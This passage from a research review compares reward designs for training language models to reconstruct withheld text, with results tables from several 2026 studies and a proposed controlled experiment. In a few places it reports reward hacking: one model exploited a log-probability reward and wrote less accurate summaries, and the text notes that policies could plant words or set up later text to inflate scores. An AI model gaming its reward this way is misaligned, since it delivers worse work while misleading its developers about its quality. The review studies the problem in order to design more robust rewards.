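The average explanation is the mean vector of a random sample of explanations. This term varies between attempts, so GRPO doesn't cancel it. It penalizes an explanation that would suit any question, much as Gurung and colleagues' contrastive reward penalizes a generic plan.

The researchers ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with groups of six. Three small language models then compared pairs of explanations for questions on logic, mathematics and physics. The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. The last column gives the expected win rate for each difference in rating, using the standard Elo formula and counting a tie as half a win.

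| Reward | Elo rating | Expected wins for the embedding reward |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1554 | – |
| Embedding plus ROUGE-L | 1542 | 52% |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 | 57% |
| Model judge | 1481 | 60% |
| Untrained baseline | 1467 | 62% |

The lead over ROUGE-L is modest. Further pre-training on textbooks, without reinforcement learning, reached 1504, almost the same as ROUGE-L. Accuracy was nearly identical for the three rewards, at 58.1% for embeddings and 58.0% for the other two, which is unsurprising because every version also earned 1 point for the right answer.

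The evaluators rated the explanations on logic, clarity, completeness and focus, but didn't check whether they matched the tutor's. The ratings therefore show which reward produced better explanations, and only indirectly which one followed the reference. The rewards may also have influenced training by different amounts. Pappone and colleagues added the explanation score to three others without adjusting for its range. They had scaled the embedding score to cover most of the range from 0 to 1, and a ROUGE-L score that varied less would have had less influence.

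### When one item on the page matters most

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond State Consistency* that word overlap, BERTScore and a strong judge all failed in the same way. They train a model to simulate an online shop by predicting the page a shopping agent will see after each action. The real page is the withheld text. To test the scores, they removed either irrelevant content from the page or the one product the agent was about to click.

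| Score | Irrelevant content removed | Needed product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word F1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour reward | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The first three scores prefer the page without the needed product, because most of its text is still there. The behaviour reward instead measures what the page leads an agent to do:

reward = exp(−|ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page)|)

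Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen agent assigns to the next action in the record. A difference of 2.3 gives a reward of 0.10. Because the reward uses the absolute value of the difference, the simulator also loses reward if its page makes the right action too obvious.

Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train one copy of the simulator on word F1 and another on the behaviour reward. Four agents shopped in the simulated shop, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real one. For each agent, they measured how many of the tasks it could solve directly in the real shop were also solved by the replayed actions. Going by the published rates, the four agents together could solve about 178 tasks directly. The replayed actions solved about 111 of these with the original simulator, 110 after training on word F1 and 120 after training on the behaviour reward.

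The gain is small, and about four of the nine extra tasks came from Qwen3-8B, the model that also supplied the training reward. When two other models supplied the reward, Qwen3-8B's gain shrank to one task or none. The behaviour reward did at least as well as word F1 in all 16 comparisons across two environments, two base models and four agents. However, those comparisons come from only four training runs per reward, so they are not fully independent.

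A similar reward could work for documents, because the text after the gap shows what the withheld passage led to. If the article continues with "The companies plan to appeal", a frozen model should assign that sentence a higher probability after attempt A than after B, with C in between. This design would have to hide the later sentence from the policy, which could otherwise write an attempt just to set it up.

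### Why the rankings disagree

Length explains part of the difference between FLIP and the shop experiment. One wrong word lowers word F1 by 0.1 in a ten-word instruction, but by only 0.005 in a 200-word passage. Word overlap can therefore work well on short texts, where most words matter, and fail on a page where getting the content right depends on one item.

Exact names are often essential in an instruction, but a medical explanation can be just as good in other words, so embeddings suit it better. Developers can also restrict word matching to the important words, as *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* does with a content reward that checks for keywords from the reference answer. Removing this reward lowered the average benchmark score by 13.0 points, while removing the style reward lowered it by 2.8. However, matching selected words isn't enough when the policy can't work out what those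 words should be, as Zhao and colleagues' name-and-number reward shows.

A stronger judge usually helps. In the FLIP comparison, accuracy rose from 27.3% with the 8-billion-parameter judge to 31.8% with the 32-billion-parameter one. But the task given to the judge can matter more than its size. Qwen3-32B did poorly when it had to score the similarity of two instructions numerically, but it provided the best reward in the AVPO experiments, where it answered a specific question and checked the answer. GPT-4o is stronger than either FLIP judge, yet it still overlooked the missing product when it scored whole pages.

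Choosing among finished texts is also easier than training on a reward, because the texts don't adapt to the score. Even when Wang and colleagues trained with word F1, the policy only wrote a response, from which a frozen model guessed the instruction, and F1 scored that guess. To inflate the score, the policy would have to plant the instruction's words in its response. In ordinary reconstruction, the policy writes the scored text itself and can adjust every word to raise the score.

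Few of these comparisons include likelihood rewards, but one study suggests they have the same weakness in training. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to summarize what several sources reveal about a user. The model trained with a log-probability reward exploited it and wrote less accurate, more repetitive summaries than models trained with a string-matching reward or by ranking whole lists.

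Changing only the evaluation measure can reverse a ranking. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, had five systems write peer reviews of scientific papers and compared these with human-written reviews using several measures. The reranker in the table is a model that takes two texts together as input and estimates how well they match. POLAR, which the researchers had used to train InternReviewer, is a reward model that also scores a text against a reference.

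| System | Preferred to the human review | Reranker | POLAR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 0.95 | −2.0 | 0.124 |
| InternReviewer | 85% | 0.90 | −0.9 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B (its starting point) | 80% | 0.79 | −2.4 | 0.140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 0.77 | −3.7 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 0.59 | −4.3 | 0.096 |

The reranker ranks the systems in the same order as the human readers do. ROUGE-L ranks Qwen3-30B first. POLAR gives InternReviewer a clear lead that the readers didn't find, as one would expect, since InternReviewer was trained on that measure.

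The researchers ran a similar comparison on authors' replies to reviews, replacing InternReviewer with InternAdvocate, a separate model trained for that task. The reranker put GPT-5.2 first, although readers ranked it third. ROUGE-L matched the readers' ranking except that it swapped the top two. All the preference rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 comparisons per system, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. The readers were also choosing the better text, and a reply can be better than the original without recovering any of its content.

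## Does training on reconstruction improve other abilities?

Models usually do better on exam-style tests after training to reconstruct withheld text. The improvement shrinks after the usual later stages of training. In the best-controlled study so far, supervised fine-tuning on the same documents gave better results with about a sixtieth of the compute. There is much less evidence about whether reconstruction training improves writing, and very little about which reward transfers best.

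Transfer to other abilities can mean three things, and a method can succeed at one and fail at another. The model may answer more test questions correctly straight after reconstruction training. Reconstruction training may also lead to better results after a later round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answers to problems. Or people may prefer the stories and reports the model writes.

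### Test scores after next-sentence training

Li and colleagues first used SFT on instructions so that each base model could follow the reconstruction prompt, then trained it with RLPT, their method with a 0/1 judge. The table shows accuracy before and after RLPT.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.4 → 59.4 | 77.8 → 80.8 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
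| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 34.7 → 36.2 | 59.7 → 64.8 | 64.9 → 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 16.7 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 39.4 | 45.5 → 47.5 |
| SuperGPQA (285 subjects) | 15.8 → 19.2 | 32.3 → 34.3 | 37.8 → 40.1 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 39.1 → 39.4 | 50.7 → 56.7 | 55.1 → 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench (competitions) | 14.4 → 15.9 | 51.7 → 52.7 | 57.6 → 59.7 |

The average gain is 4.2 points for Qwen3-4B but only 2.0 for the stronger Qwen3-8B. The largest single gain, Llama's 11.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, overstates its improvement in ability. Guessing among the four options per question would score 25%, so Llama, which scored 16.7% before training, must often have failed to give a valid answer. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.1 points on the same test equals 16 of the test's 198 questions.

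On mathematics, Li and colleagues also tested what happens when RLVR follows. These are Qwen3-4B's scores, where AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction SFT only | 83.6 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| RLPT | 87.4 | 77.1 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| RLVR | 89.1 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
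| RLPT, then RLVR | 90.6 | 79.7 | 42.1 | 29.9 | 29.0 |

RLPT alone improves the average score nearly as much as RLVR alone, but their gains overlap. RLPT adds 5.8 points on its own and 1.8 points when RLVR follows it, so RLVR would have supplied about two-thirds of RLPT's benefit anyway.

These tables compare RLPT only with the model it started from. Li and colleagues didn't spend the same compute on SFT or try an overlap, embedding or likelihood reward. They also added curated mathematics questions and answers to the web text, so some of the mathematical improvement may come from practising ordinary questions. The results show that the whole recipe works, but not how much of the improvement comes from reconstruction or from the judge.

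### Controls that damage the model

Dong and colleagues, who reward exact matches on the next token, did include a control. Their 14-billion-parameter model could already reason at length before this training, which raised its score from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro. The trained model also beat a 32-billion-parameter model by 14.6 points on MMLU-Pro, but the larger model had to answer without reasoning. Reasoning alone raised the original 14B model's score by 20.5 points.

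They then ran RLVR on 256 problems and tested the models on 200 others:

| Training before RLVR | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary next-token training on the same text | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Next-token prediction with reasoning and reward | 56.3 | 58.3 |

The reward beats ordinary training by 45 points, but the text consisted of competition problems with finished solutions, which leave out the long reasoning the model was used to writing. Training on them alone probably taught it to stop reasoning. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* reports that two instruction-tuned models also got significantly worse after continued pre-training on its long documents, and suggests that the training may have disrupted their ability to follow instructions. Damaged models are easy to beat, so we can learn little from either control about the value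 of reconstruction.

### A likelihood reward against more pre-training

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoided this problem by starting from a base model, which has no such habits to lose. Their policy writes a trace before one randomly chosen token in each document and earns

reward = log p(token | context, trace) − log p′(token | context)

where p′ is the probability under a slowly updated copy of the policy that sees no trace. The second term cancels within a group, so the method amounts to a log-probability reward on one token, without a supervised term.

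The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests for Qwen3-1.7B. All three models received the same later training, which was SFT on reasoning examples followed by RLVR.

| Training | Straight after | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Next-token training on as many tokens as RLP | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP's lead over next-token training halves after later training, from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound. With a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP's lead over the base model shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8, and RLP finishes two points behind on one of the three summary scores, for sampled answers to science questions. An overall lead of nearly three points is still worth having, but the scores straight after training greatly overstate it.

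RLP takes much more compute per token than next-token training. In a separate comparison, next-token training used 35 times as many tokens to make up for this, and RLP still scored higher, 43.4 to 38.0, from a starting score of 34.2. That comparison stops before later training, when leads usually shrink.

The choice of documents made little difference. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on six collections, including academic papers, textbooks, web pages and reasoning examples, and the copies' average scores all fell between 41.4 and 43.4. This suggests that the model mostly learned a habit of useful reasoning, since such different collections are unlikely to teach the same facts.

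They also trained the same base model with Dong and colleagues' exact-match reward, a rare comparison of how two reward families affect transfer. When both methods scored the same number of tokens, the likelihood reward led by 46.0 to 36.7 in mathematics and by 38.8 to 34.4 in science. When both processed the same number of tokens, the leads were only 2.1 and 1.2 points, although exact match then scored more positions in each document. A likelihood reward can give a nearly right trace a higher score than a useless one even if both lead to the wrong token, which should help most with a weak base model. The comparison used single-token targets, so it doesn't show which reward works better for a paragraph. On targets of five tokens, Hwang and colleagues found a difference of at most half a point between exact match and embedding similarity on long-document tasks.

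### Supervised training on the same solutions

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, argue that all these studies left out the right control. They had 421,000 brief solutions from a mathematics forum, with no reasoning traces, and 152,000 long reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong open model. Their control, mixed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains on both sets together so that the model learns from the brief solutions without losing its ability to reason at length.

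They compared five ways to prepare a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, each followed by the same RLVR. The two reconstruction methods started from the model trained on reasoning examples. These are averages over six sets of competition problems:

| Preparation | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning examples only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| The same, then next-token reconstruction | 50.8 | 64.2 |
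| The same, then next-sentence reconstruction | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| SFT on brief solutions, then on reasoning examples | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Mixed SFT | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Training on reconstruction added about five points after RLVR compared with reasoning examples alone, but mixed SFT added more than eight. Each reconstruction method also used over 60 times as many GPU hours as SFT on the same solutions. Mixed SFT scored highest on three broader tests as well, though by only one point on MMLU-Pro.

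Mixed SFT ranks last before RLVR and first after it. It starts last because the model has learned two conflicting styles of answer and often uses the wrong one, which RLVR quickly corrects. A researcher who stopped before RLVR would have rejected the best method. The fourth row follows the same training order as the next-token control in the RLP study, with ordinary text first and reasoning examples second. Tang and colleagues found that the second stage partly erases what the first one taught. RLP might therefore have a smaller lead, or none, over a model trained on both kinds of text together.

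One objection is that reconstruction is so slow that it covers far fewer of the solutions. To test this, Tang and colleagues added a reconstruction stage between mixed SFT and RLVR, after the model had seen all the solutions. Scores then fell on all four competitions they report, by 0.3 to 2.0 points.

The traces help to explain why reconstruction fell behind. Dong and colleagues' method trains on tokens that a model is uncertain about, on the theory that predicting them requires reasoning. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,048 such tokens and found that the policy could predict about 48% of them directly, without a trace. Accuracy with a trace rose from 29% to 55% during training, so much of the improvement only brought it up to the level of direct prediction. Meanwhile, the traces shrank to a few templates that completed the nearby phrase. When the researchers changed the training to keep the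 traces long and varied, the final scores were slightly lower, so the collapse can't be the main reason.

The study used only one base model, and both the training text and most of the tests were competition mathematics. Any test problems left in the forum data would favour SFT, which trains the model on the solutions word for word. On the newest AIME, from 2026, next-sentence reconstruction scored 72.2 to mixed SFT's 70.4, but on the 2026 problems of another competition it was 5.5 points behind. Mixed SFT also needs long reasoning examples, but the reconstruction methods in this study depended on the same ones.

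### Choosing the missing text instead of writing it

It may be possible to avoid the difficulty of scoring free-form attempts if a policy can gain as much by picking the right passage from a list. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* tests this with long documents. The policy matches K shuffled paragraphs to their gaps and answers with a list of letters. A correct list scores 1. A list with mistakes scores the fraction of letters in the right place if it uses every letter exactly once, and any other answer scores 0. A random ordering gets one paragraph right on average, so guessing scores about 0.125 with eight paragraphs.

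The training set had 14,000 books, scientific papers and code files, averaging 49,000 tokens each. K rose from 2 to 8 during training. The table shows the effect on scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as tracking a variable through a long text or finding the most frequent words in one.

| Length of test document | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 73.8 → 78.4 | 74.2 → 78.8 |
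| 64,000 tokens | 68.4 → 72.6 | 61.2 → 71.4 |
| 128,000 tokens | 64.4 → 65.7 | 40.9 → 51.2 |

Llama gained most on variable tracking, where its score at 64,000 tokens rose from 54.0 to 77.2. With 30,000 documents, Qwen's average gain grew from about three points to nearly ten. Question answering improved less evenly. Qwen's score on one set of questions at 128,000 tokens fell from 70.6 to 65.0.

Scores on LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about real documents, improved moderately at most lengths. The trained Qwen model scored 33.8%, against 33.2% for SFT on 46,000 question-answer pairs written by a stronger model. Llama scored 30.4%, against 31.2% for SFT. Random guessing would score 25%, so neither method made these small models good at the test. The set-up was also fragile, because Qwen ended up about four points below its starting score on RULER when every training document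 had the same number of gaps, whichever number the researchers chose.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) applies multiple choice to shorter passages. GPT-5 removes several important steps from a solution or textbook passage and writes plausible but wrong alternatives. The model being trained has to find the original steps among nine options. With only three options, it often chose correctly by spotting flaws in the wrong ones, without working out the missing steps.

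The same study also had the model fill the gap in free form, with a model judge scoring each attempt. On over 83% of the mathematics items, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts, so those items gave no training signal. The model had been through so much reinforcement learning that it tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch. When it chose from nine options instead, over 70% of the items produced a mixture of successes and failures.

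That model had stopped improving on its original training problems. Another 1,100 GPU hours on the same problems raised its scores by only 0.6 points in mathematics, 1.0 in programming and 0.1 in science. With multiple-choice gap-filling questions added, the same amount of compute raised them by 2.7, 2.1 and 3.5 points. Most of the tests weren't multiple choice, so the improvement doesn't come only from practice with the format. But Lu and colleagues didn't train on free-form attempts or try SFT on the same passages. GPT-5 also chose the gaps and wrote the wrong answers, which added some of its knowledge to the training data.

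Test scores can therefore improve without free-form scoring. Better writing may still require it, since a policy that only picks answer letters isn't trained to compose passages.

### Writing that people judge

Few studies have collected human judgments. Readers in Gurung and Lapata's study slightly preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans, but there were only 20 comparisons per pair of methods. The studies above measured performance on mathematics, science, programming and long documents, where a program can mark the answers.

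*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides better human evidence for a method that withholds text without asking a model to reconstruct it. Five copies of a model receive the same writing prompt or report, but one copy's version has 20% of the text missing. All five write a story or summary, then vote on which of them had the incomplete version. Each copy loses reward when it receives votes and earns reward when it votes correctly. Removing the text only makes one copy's task harder, so nothing has to be scored against the missing text.

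Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the untrained one 80% of the time on prompts like those in training and 85% on a separate writing benchmark. Withholding text seems to contribute to the improvement. After training on a mathematical version of the game, the model solved 79.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 71.6% when all five copies of the model saw the full text during training and 68.2% before training.

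Wang and colleagues also tested each trained model on tasks it hadn't been trained on, with GPT-4o as the judge. After training on summaries, the model wrote stories that beat the untrained model's in 59.1% of comparisons. Training on stories improved summaries slightly. Training on mathematics made both worse: the model's stories won 40.9% of comparisons, and its summaries won between 41.7% and 45.6%. RLPT, RPT and mixed SFT all relied partly or wholly on mathematical text, so their higher test scores are no reason to expect better prose, and their prose could be worse.

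### An experiment to compare the four rewards

To find out which reward transfers best, researchers would need to vary only the reward. They could start with one base model, a short round of SFT to teach it the format, and one collection of documents that mixes news, fiction, science and mathematics. Every run would use the same gaps, some a sentence long and some a paragraph. Researchers should select the gaps without using any of the rewards, because a filter based on word overlap, for example, could favour the overlap reward.

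Four runs would use word overlap, embedding similarity, likelihood and an equivalence judge. The likelihood run should leave out the supervised term, or it would be partly SFT. Three more runs would serve as controls:

- Mixed SFT on the same documents and a set of reasoning examples, which the other runs would also see before reconstruction begins.
- Random rewards, as in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments, to measure what the training procedure does by itself.
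- Multiple choice on the same gaps, to test whether free-form attempts are worth the trouble.

All the runs should use the same total compute, including the compute used by the judge. Rewards that take less compute to calculate would then get more training steps, an advantage that should count. Also reporting scores at an equal number of gaps would separate the quality of a reward from the compute it needs. Repeating each setup with three random seeds would make 21 runs, so a small model is the realistic choice.

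Each model would then go through the same RLVR and take the same tests before and after it. No test should use a metric or judge that was used in training. Programs can mark the closed-answer questions. To test how much withheld content an attempt recovers, a model from a different family could answer questions about that content using only the attempt, and people could check a sample of its answers. For stories and research reports, readers should compare pairs without knowing which model wrote them or seeing any original text, so that they judge quality rather than resemblance to the original.

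The human evaluation would have to be much larger than usual. Detecting a true preference of 60%, where 50% means no preference, with 80% power takes about 190 independent comparisons for each pair of methods, and detecting a preference of 55% takes about 780. Comparing each reward only with mixed SFT, instead of with every other run, would keep the total manageable.

If the four rewards produced similar results, all much better than the random reward, the choice of reward would matter less than the practice in reasoning about missing text. If mixed SFT again did better than reconstruction training on test questions but worse on the reports, reconstruction would have a use that the existing studies could not have found because they focus on mathematics.
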